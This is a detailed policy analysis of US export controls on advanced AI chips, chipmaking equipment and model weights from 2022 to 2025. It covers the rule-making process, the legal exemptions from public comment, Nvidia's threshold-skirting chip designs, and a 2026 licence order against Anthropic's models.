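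The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted formal comments to BIS in January 2023, three months after the United States had imposed the controls alone. It asked for narrow controls adopted jointly with other countries (SIA 2023). There was also a public briefing, but the Federal Register did not publish the *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022) until October 13, 2022.

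Foreign governments had more opportunity to object. American officials spent months in talks with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Britain, and negotiated with Taiwan over chips. The Dutch refused to stop ASML from selling its older lithography machines to China.

Some people directly affected by the regulation had no such access. One provision barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, and it applied to engineers who already worked in them. Estevez acknowledged it had "surprised a lot of people". When a reporter asked how many people had been forced to leave their jobs, he had no figure. He also said concerns about universities had played no part in the decision.

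Officials kept the planning quiet mainly to stop China from learning "the magnitude" of what they intended. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to stock up on chips and machines. The secrecy only partly worked. CSIS reports that Chinese companies had been expecting broader controls on equipment and were already buying far more than the market seemed to need.

Estevez said that the regulation did not surprise allies or industry, but this is probably truer of its general direction than of its scope. Secrecy also limited domestic debate, whether or not officials wanted it to, because people outside the companies and governments that officials chose to consult did not know about the plan.

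### Pelosi's visit and the decision to go first

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on August 2, 2022. China responded with military exercises. In the week after she left, almost 200 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defence zone, more than a dozen warships sailed nearby, and the army fired missiles into the surrounding waters. Nearly all communication between the American and Chinese governments stopped.

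One official told Chivvis and Hsia that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the controls. Another described an "enabling environment" to The Wire China but denied that the controls were a direct response. The most likely explanation is that the crisis weakened an argument for waiting. Everyone involved knew that a chip ban would harm relations with China, but by mid-August those relations were already much worse.

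The visit affected when the government acted more than whether it did. Biden had already approved the plan, and Sullivan had described its purpose to the toolmakers five months earlier. Officials had other reasons to hurry. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. SMIC's progress in July also suggested that American tools were helping it advance faster than officials had thought.

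The crisis also explains the August letters better than it explains the October date. Estevez said the timing "just worked out" when asked why the regulation came out when it did. The regulation was extremely complex, and the government issued it when it was ready.

The United States issued the regulation before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to match it. Estevez called acting first a "down payment". Allies had been asking the United States to show that it would accept losses of its own, and the regulation did that. Only American companies made about eleven of the types of tool on the new list, so China could not immediately buy them elsewhere. Dutch or Japanese companies might eventually develop substitutes, but Estevez expected to have an agreement before they did.

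Officials could control the chips without allied laws because the foreign direct product rule already covered factories abroad. Estevez recalled that several governments were happier for Washington to impose the rule than to negotiate their own limits, because they could then blame the Americans for the lost sales.

Talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments sped up after October. In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his counterparts separately near the White House, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow the American lead. This suggests Raimondo's fear of acting alone was exaggerated, at least over a few months. But the allies' controls remained looser than the American ones, and more patient talks might have produced a similar agreement without the friction.

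### Was it the bureaucracy?

Unelected officials in the executive branch originated the October 2022 controls. They can be called a bureaucracy in a broad sense, but the word is misleading because it usually refers to permanent agencies and their civil servants, and many of the architects were political appointees who had recently worked at think tanks. They designed the controls, and the president's support got the design past the departments that objected. Pressure from Congress and the interests of the agencies explain less of the decision.

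A theory based on bureaucratic interest holds that agencies favour policies that suit their missions and increase their power. It fits Treasury, which defended economic ties, and the Pentagon, which wanted a military advantage. It fits State less well, since State backed a measure that was certain to cause diplomatic trouble, and it fits Commerce worst. Export controls turned Commerce's BIS from an obscure office into one of the most important in Washington, yet the department's leaders were among those urging delay. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), they were still more receptive to industry than other departments two years later, when toolmakers lobbied to soften new controls on Huawei's factories. The White House, State, Energy and Defense overruled Commerce.

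Supporters of tougher controls called the people obstructing them the "bureaucracy." Two Republican House committee chairmen, McCaul and Gallagher (2023), complained to Sullivan that BIS was not following White House policy and that the bureaucracy was failing on export controls.

Civil servants still did essential work, though mostly on how to carry out an aim that others had chosen. McGuire was a civil servant, and so were many of the experts who went through the lists of tools. Estevez credits BIS's staff with knowing how to use the legal powers available to them.

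Political scientists use the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who promote a particular solution and wait for a chance to get it adopted. The term suits Chhabra and his colleagues, who brought a worked-out plan into government and had the principals' approval for their approach within months. A former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in". Slesinger, in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, guessed that a small White House team protected by its superiors had driven the policy. He was a former government employee with no inside knowledge of the case, but the later interviews largely support his guess.

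Estevez describes the controls as a continuation of work by Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser under Trump.

Sullivan and, in the end, Biden backed the staff, who could not have overruled two cabinet departments without the president's support. A president who shared Yellen's views could have stopped the plan or limited it to a longer list of military buyers. But Biden chose between positions that his officials had developed, and he does not seem to have asked for a chip ban before they proposed one.

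Members of Congress pressed for action throughout. In March 2021 a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021) repeated a request from the previous December to apply the foreign direct product rule to SMIC, and Rubio and McCaul (2022) made the same request a year later. Hagerty and Cotton (2022) asked Raimondo whether she would replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing" in SMIC's Entity List entry. The existing wording applied the strictest limits only to equipment uniquely required for advanced chips, which left out machines that could also make older ones.

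With Democrats in control of both chambers, these legislators, all Republicans, could embarrass Commerce but not compel it to act. BIS had already fended off repeated demands from lawmakers for a master list of emerging technologies, according to Rhodium Group. Rhodium also argues that the White House wanted to get ahead of the Republicans before the November 2022 elections. That may have added to the hurry that autumn, but it does not explain why the principals had approved the strategy more than a year earlier.

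The legislators' requests also differed from what the administration did. Their letters focused on SMIC. McCaul and Cotton went further and asked for licences on design software for every user under Chinese control, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*. Congressional pressure therefore helps to explain the restrictions on China's chip industry, but the ban on selling AI chips to China came from the NSC staff.

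## How export law lets the government act without asking the public first

No law required officials to show the public the October 2022 controls before they took effect. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the procedures that other federal regulators must follow. Officials can also impose a control on a single company by private letter. In June 2026, such a letter led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for all customers.

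### An ordinary regulation and an export control

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, most federal agencies must normally publish a draft rule and take public comments before issuing the final one. The agency must answer the important comments, and the final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. A company or campaign group that still objects can sue. The court then examines the agency's record, including the comments and replies, and can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious problem or failed to explain its choice. Agencies take comments seriously partly because they expect to defend themselves in court.

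ECRA exempts export controls from nearly all of this. The exemption, in section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, removes the duty to publish a draft for comment and the right to sue under the APA, except in certain penalty cases. The president must instead notify the Senate banking committee and the House foreign affairs committee before changing the export regulations and explain why, but the section does not let the committees block the change.

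| | Ordinary regulation | Interim final rule on exports | "Is informed" letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it takes effect | Agency publishes a draft | Officials notify two committees of Congress | Officials write to the company |
| Public comment | Before the decision | After the decision | None |
| Start date | Usually 30 days or more after the final text | At once or soon after release | When the company receives it |
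| Who can read it | Anyone | Anyone | The company, unless someone discloses it |
| Court review | Full review of the agency's reasons | Mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution | The same limited claims |

The limited claims are hard to win because judges do not consider whether the policy was well reasoned or whether officials overlooked something.

In the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also relied on the APA's exemption for "a military or foreign affairs function". That exemption would have excused the bureau from taking comments even without ECRA, but it would have left court review in place. The bureau cited the same function to exempt the rule from the executive order that makes agencies weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. It prepared no analysis of the rule's effect on small businesses, because the law requires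 one only when an agency has to take comments. The White House budget office did send the drafts to six departments for review, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*.

The export law of 1979, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, contained the same exemption. But it added that officials should, "to the extent practicable", publish new controls in draft and take comments first. If a control had to start immediately, officials were to take comments afterwards and then reissue it in final form. ECRA's section on procedure has no such passage.

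Losing the passage may have changed little in practice, because it only stated an intention and the same law kept the courts from enforcing it. BIS says it issued most of its rules without first publishing a draft even in earlier decades.

### The route that includes public comment

ECRA does require public comment in one place, section 4817, which deals with "emerging and foundational technologies". Lawyers call it section 1758, its number in the original act. The American Institute of Physics traces the effort behind the section to Ed Royce and Eliot Engel, then the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

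The export law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the president to run a regular process in which departments identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would slow the technology's spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". The Commerce Department then sets controls on the technologies identified.

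BIS began this process in 2018 with the request for comments that Matheny answered. It later asked how to define and identify foundational technologies.

AI chips and the machines that make them would have been natural candidates for the section 1758 process. BIS instead used its general power to add goods to its control list, citing "regional stability." In the October 2022 rule, BIS explained that there was an "urgent need" to counter China's actions and that a section 1758 rule would have included a comment period. The same statute offered both options, and BIS chose the one that let it act before taking public comments. Section 1758 does not require officials to use it for every new technology.

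BIS officials told GAO that they started developing the rule in spring 2022, drawing on public comments from 2018 and on information that the NSC had sent them in January. The 2018 commenters were answering a general question about which technologies might deserve control, and could not comment on performance limits that nobody had written yet.

### How the October 2022 rule took effect

BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once or soon after release while the agency takes comments for a later revision. It released the text on October 7, 2022, and the controls on chipmaking equipment took effect that day. The restrictions on Americans who help advanced Chinese chip factories took effect on October 12, a day before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The controls on AI chips and supercomputers, including those covering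 foreign factories, took effect on October 21.

The restriction on Americans shows how far BIS could stretch its powers by announcement. ECRA requires the government to control any help Americans give to certain activities, such as foreign military intelligence and work on nuclear weapons and missiles. Most Chinese chip factories are commercial businesses, but BIS reasoned that advanced chips can contribute to weapons programmes and that military-civil fusion keeps an American engineer from knowing where the chips will go. The export regulations already allowed BIS to "inform" Americans that a particular activity needs a licence, and it used the October rule to inform all of them at once.

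BIS also tried to limit the disruption. Goods already on a dock or in transit on October 7 could continue to China if they left by November 7. Companies not based in China or certain other restricted countries could keep assembling and testing the controlled chips in China until April 2023, provided the final customers were elsewhere. BIS estimated that the rule would add 1,700 licence applications a year.

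### Who commented, and what changed

In December the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) moved the deadline for comments from December 12 to January 31, 2023, to give people more time to study the rule. By late February the official docket listed 49 comments. BIS counted 43 of them as responsive and sorted their points into 78 topics.

Trade associations were prominent among those who sent comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) filed its comments on January 13. The US-China Business Council, which represents nearly 280 American companies that do business with China, filed its *USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) the same day. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad.

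The Bureau of Industry and Security did not name the commenters in its published reply, but the reply shows that a few wrote about larger questions. One wanted closer ties with China to reduce the risk of war. Another called the rule the best option for keeping AI and supercomputers out of the wrong hands, and the bureau replied only that it agreed.

BIS replied in October 2023, a year after the controls began, as part of two new rules. The most useful change was to how it measured chips. The 2022 rule had multiplied the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip performing 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second would reach that limit.

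But commenters pointed out that the industry has no agreed definition of an "operation". AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An engineer who counts this as two operations might give a chip a score of 4,800, while a colleague who counts it as one would give the same chip 2,400 and conclude that it needs no licence. BIS admitted that the measure was ambiguous and replaced it with a defined formula for "total processing performance".

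BIS also replaced its catch-all control, which covered anything on its list that exceeded the chip limits, with specific entries in nine categories. It said it had never meant to cover internet routers and other telecommunications equipment, and it added five warning signs to help companies spot suspicious orders. Most of the new provisions took effect after a 30-day delay.

Objections to the policy itself had no visible effect. One commenter argued that China's military relies mainly on older chips, and BIS answered that the most advanced weapons depend on the best ones. BIS also rejected the suggestion that companies' own compliance programmes made new controls unnecessary, saying that such programmes only follow the rules as written. It accepted that Chinese suppliers might replace American ones and promised to watch for this. Many commenters had asked for narrower controls, but the 2023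 rules extended them to more chips and countries.

### Was the secrecy justified?

When commenters asked for more notice, BIS cited the risk of stockpiling, which was also why officials had kept the planning quiet. That is a strong argument for giving little notice of equipment controls, because a machine already in a Chinese factory can keep producing chips for years. BIS seems to have recognized that the argument is weaker for chips, since it applied the equipment controls immediately but waited two weeks to apply the chip controls.

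The argument is weaker as a reason for publishing no draft at all. When one commenter recalled that BIS used to publish drafts, BIS replied that those drafts had covered goods the State Department already controlled, so there was less urgency. By September 2022 AI chips were also partly controlled, because the August letters to Nvidia and, as Wilson Sonsini notes, its rival AMD had already limited their sales. BIS could have left the letters in force while it took comments on a draft.

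However, a letter binds only the company that receives it. Secrecy was also valuable for the part of the rule that cut off Chinese chip designers from factories in Taiwan, because a published draft would have warned them and they could have rushed in orders.

The drawbacks of secrecy are easier to document. BIS admitted that it had expected some unintended effects and had issued the rule in interim form so that it could correct them later. Companies told GAO that some exporters stopped shipping until they understood the rule, and that suppliers to one factory in China disagreed about what they could send. One commenter thought BIS staff were not ready to explain the rule when it came out. Another warned that small firms would either break the rules unknowingly or give up legitimate sales to be safe.

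BIS consulted one group before the release, an advisory committee of industry and government representatives. This did not prevent the problem with the chip formula, which BIS later fixed with the committee's help. Such consultation, like Sullivan's call with the large toolmakers, gave some companies earlier warning than others. But access did not guarantee a favourable result, since Nvidia had plenty of it and still lost its sales.

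Under ECRA, the United States should use export controls "only after full consideration" of their effect on the economy, as one commenter pointed out to BIS. An exporter who believes BIS skipped this step cannot ask a court to enforce it under the APA. BIS published several pages of reasons for the 2022 rule, but gave readers much less information for judging its costs.

On balance, secrecy protected the equipment controls and the limits on foreign factories. But a short comment period would probably have caught the worst drafting errors in the chip provisions at little risk. Some of the companies GAO interviewed asked BIS to publish drafts again. BIS said it might keep using interim final rules.

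### Letters to a single company

Officials can act even faster by sending a named company an "is informed" letter. The company then needs a licence for certain exports because officials see an unacceptable risk that the goods will be used for a prohibited purpose. Under the 2022 rule, only the deputy assistant secretary for export administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give this notice. They can give it orally if a written version follows within two working days.

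Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. The government does not publish them. They often come before a public rule, as they did in 2022, so they can serve as a temporary measure while officials finish the rule. But the procedure does not require officials to issue a rule after sending a letter.

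### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the company's most capable models, which it had just released. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so that night it shut off both models for everyone and kept its older models available.

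Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. The government did not publish the letter or explain it publicly.

An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had found a way around the safeguards against misuse. The models were good at finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, so officials worried about cyberattacks. They had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models should stay locked for perhaps a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defences.

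*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the warning came from an Amazon researcher, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on, and that the jailbreak was in Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that models already on the market had the same weakness.

The government had a better case for acting quickly here than in 2022. Attackers can use a model as soon as it is available, so a month of public comment would have given them a month to misuse it. Secrecy was harder to defend, because Anthropic had to tell its customers about the order within hours. Attackers then knew the government was concerned, while other developers did not know what standard their models had to meet.

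Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation that lets BIS require licences when exports might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but it knows of no earlier case in which BIS used these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide, including those from allied countries.

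The other ground was Section 4817, which covers emerging technologies and allows "interim controls", such as telling a person that an export needs a licence. Commerce relied on it in 2026 without taking comments, although BIS had avoided it in 2022 because it came with a comment period.

The text allows these interim controls on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the subsection that requires public comment. On a strict reading, Commerce had to complete that process before imposing the controls. The government could answer that interim controls are useful only if officials can impose them before a slow process ends. That is a reasonable purpose for the clause, but the wording fits the strict reading better.

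### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if Commerce could control the models, it could legally stop their use only if that use involved an export. A customer types a prompt, Anthropic's computers run the model, and the customer receives text. The customer never obtains the model's weights, the numbers set during training that someone would need to copy the model.

Export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The dispute is over what counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access alone does not reveal a technology. BIS had also told companies in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export.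 Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

The government's best reply is that a customer can get something close to the technology through "distillation", which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies copy its models' abilities this way.

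But for ordinary software, the export rules do not count giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat the mere possibility of copying more strictly for AI.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, that a particular answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item. Under that theory, the government could, for instance, stop a model from giving foreigners certain weapons designs. The theory would not justify this order, which named whole models rather than particular answers.

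The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because showing someone the weights probably is a release. But the government relaxed that part early. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

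Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, one of the few claims ECRA allows. The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave a court little time to decide whether it had been lawful.

### A decision by one department

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked what tests the department had run, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether it had followed the public notice process and what would persuade it to withdraw the order. Under the APA, an agency would have had to answer many of these questions to defend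 a regulation in court.

The members' question about other models was especially important because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out. A published standard for all developers would have made that suspicion easier to test.

At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself, through a Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. His account does not contradict the earlier reports, because a warning from Amazon could have prompted a genuine assessment. But without a public record, nobody outside the government can check what officials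 knew when Lutnick signed the letter.

Kessler also testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it. The departments that review licence applications do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more security.

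In 2022, the NSC staff had to defend their plan against Treasury and Commerce, even though the public could not see it. ECRA had removed the public check. In 2026, a cabinet secretary used powers from the same statute without that internal review, which turned out to be optional for letters. In such a review, officials from other departments might have noticed that the order would lock out Anthropic's own engineers, or asked why a rule about foreign military intelligence should apply to a Canadian legal software user.

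The order also changed the meaning of an executive order that President Trump had issued ten days earlier, on June 2. That executive order invited AI developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release, and it deliberately avoided requiring a licence. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. On June 26 another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

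## How the controls grew from 2023 to January 2025

In October 2023, BIS replaced the chip test it had issued in October 2022. It added computer memory and more factory tools to the controls in December 2024. In January 2025, it extended the licence requirement for the best AI chips, which had covered China and about 40 other countries, to the whole world.

Much of the growth came from a cycle that is hard to avoid when a government sets numerical limits on a product. Officials pick a limit, a company designs a chip that falls just below it, and officials move the limit once they learn what the new chip can do. Designing such a chip is legal, and the company has good reason to do it. The Wire China reports that China supplied 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022.

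### How Nvidia designed chips around the limits

Under the 2022 test, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second times bits per operation. The second was for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives it as 600 gigabytes a second.

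Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the calculation and then exchanges results with the others. If the connection is slow, expensive chips sit idle until the results arrive.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 624 times 8 is 4,992, which is over the limit. (The sheet also gives a figure twice as high, for a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model.) The connection runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit, so the A100 needed a licence.

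Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. The chip kept the A100's processing power, and so its score of 4,992, but its connection was a third slower, at 400 gigabytes a second, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. That took it outside the control. Engineers can partly make up for a slower connection by having chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. The Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote that some uncontrolled chips were "nearly comparable" to the controlled ones for training AI. CSIS also points out that a manufacturer could get around the test by selling chips with adjustable connections and letting the buyer speed them up afterwards.

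In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test, as Baker McKenzie explains, and added a measure called performance density. The change was confusing enough that BIS mistakenly told one commenter, in the document announcing the change, that it was keeping connection speed.

The A100 and A800 both scored 4,992 under the new formula for total processing performance. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China, whatever its connection speed, so Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 there without one.

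Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. An A100 has about 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had split the design into three equal chips, each would score only 1,664 but still have a density of about 6.0. Each would need a licence under the 2023 rule, which covers data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

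BIS also created a lighter control for weaker data-centre chips, which sellers could ship to China after notifying the government. It covered chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside both categories. It is usually reported to perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, 32 points too low for the first category. It has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 2.9, too low for the second. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 but disabled much of its processing, which lowered the score without reducing the area.

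| Chip | Processing score | Connection (gigabytes a second) | Density | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 was mediocre for training models but good for running them. It has less than half the A100's processing power, but BIS no longer limited connection speed, so Nvidia could give it a faster connection than the A100's. Its memory is also about twice as fast. Memory speed matters most when a company runs a finished model for its users, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching the model's weights.

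### The dispute over the 2023 limit

Officials argued for months about where to set the new limit. According to The Wire China, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The three other departments involved and the White House rejected this. The detail comes from one anonymous source, though four former officials confirmed the long argument over the limit. The proposal fits Commerce's position in 2022, when its leaders were also more cautious than the NSC.

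Commerce opposed only part of the update. Secretary Raimondo supported extending the controls to more countries and tightening them in other ways. In December 2023, two months after the rule came out, she warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around the limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Her own department had wanted to allow such a chip. The H20, one such chip, was still uncontrolled when Biden left office, though former Biden officials say they would have controlled it eventually.

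The 2023 rule also responded to public reports, cited by BIS, that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It required licences to sell the most powerful chips to more than 40 additional countries, and to sell them anywhere to companies headquartered in China. BIS would normally approve the licences for the additional countries. The rule did not yet restrict Chinese companies from renting computing time from foreign data centres, but BIS asked cloud companies for their views on rules for such customers.

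Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at BIS under Biden, called drawing these lines "a fraught process". She said officials did their best with information that kept changing.

### Memory and chipmaking tools in December 2024

A month before the 2023 rule, Huawei had released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The 2022 controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or better. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used older lithography machines and printed each fine pattern in several passes. CSIS compares this to building a detailed picture from several simple stencils.

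The controls of December 2, 2024, were partly a response to China's progress in making its own chips. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is memory chips stacked in layers and placed very close to the processor. CSIS says this memory raises the flow of data from about 25 gigabytes a second to 3,350. Without it, a fast AI chip often sits idle until data arrives.

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supplied nearly all high-bandwidth memory in 2023, and Huawei's best AI processors used Samsung's. Restricting exports of this memory to China could therefore weaken chips that Chinese companies designed themselves, which limits on Nvidia's products could not do. The restriction did not stop sales of Nvidia's H20, which shipped with the memory already attached.

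BIS also closed a gap in its controls on machines by applying the foreign direct product rule to certain equipment made abroad. Until then, an American toolmaker that could not ship a machine from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory could still make the same machine in a foreign plant and sell it from there, as long as no American took part. According to CSIS, the new rule was so broad that a single American chip could bring foreign equipment under US control. But BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies made many of the most important machines and whose own controls were looser, so the rule restricted less in practice than its legal reach suggests.

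Another gap was at SMIC, which had one factory for advanced chips that could not buy American tools and another for older chips that could. An overhead track carried silicon wafers between them, so in practice they worked as one factory. BIS told exporters to treat such physical links as a warning sign. It also added 140 companies to the Entity List and applied stricter limits to 16 organisations connected to Huawei's supply chain.

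In response to news in October 2024 that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, BIS issued a separate rule that increased scrutiny of chip factories and their customers. The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and exporters had to comply by January 31, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). Public comments were due by March 14.

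### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was the bureau's most ambitious AI regulation. Earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China's military. The new rule also limited how many chips companies could install in most other countries.

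It divided the world into three tiers. The first was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The third tier, China and other countries under US arms embargoes, stayed under the existing restrictions. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Singapore and some NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

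A buyer in the middle tier could get chips in several ways. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no licence, and that the overwhelming majority of orders were this small. Most chips could still go to larger orders, since one large data centre can take more than dozens of universities.

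Larger orders from companies without special approval counted towards a national cap, which BIS set at 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts this to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. That is 15,800 points per chip, about the score of an H100. A chip with twice that score would use up the cap twice as fast. The cap could double for a country whose government agreed to match American security policies.

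Companies that met strict security standards could get more chips. An approved company from a middle-tier country could install the equivalent of up to 320,000 GPUs in one country by 2027 without using any of the national cap. BIS calculated these limits to keep such companies' clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. BIS thought a one-generation lead over friendly countries was enough, although in 2022 Sullivan had rejected a lead of a couple of generations over China as too small.

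An approved American company could build data centres abroad more freely, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter in countries outside the first tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries. A company with a million GPUs could install up to 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates. The White House said this would help keep "frontier training at home".

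The rule also introduced the first controls on AI model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Running without interruption at the 16-bit speed on Nvidia's data sheet, 10,000 A100s would take about a year to perform that many operations. BIS would normally refuse to license exports of these weights to organisations from outside the first tier. Companies based in the first tier could store them in most countries if they met security standards.

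BIS treated weights more strictly than chips because a thief can copy weights instantly and send them anywhere. It warned that a terrorist group that obtained a model's weights might keep the model's abilities permanently. Anyone with the weights can also more easily remove safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping with a biological weapon. The controls covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American rules, but did not stop people abroad from using a model over the internet. Commerce took a very different approach to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

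BIS used training compute to decide which models to control because research showed that it was a reasonable guide to their abilities. The same idea had persuaded NSC officials in 2021, and it was now the basis for a legal threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted unpublished models less capable than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal them. As a result, a Chinese company that published a stronger model would free some American models from the control.

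The rule had aims beyond keeping chips from China. BIS argued that slowing the spread of the largest clusters and best models would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. It also wanted the rest of the world to use American AI, which is hard to combine with a limit on sales. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that having more American technology abroad gives China more chances to obtain it, while tighter limits leave gaps in the market that Chinese companies might fill.

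### Was the rule drafted in secret?

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, said the rule was "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review."

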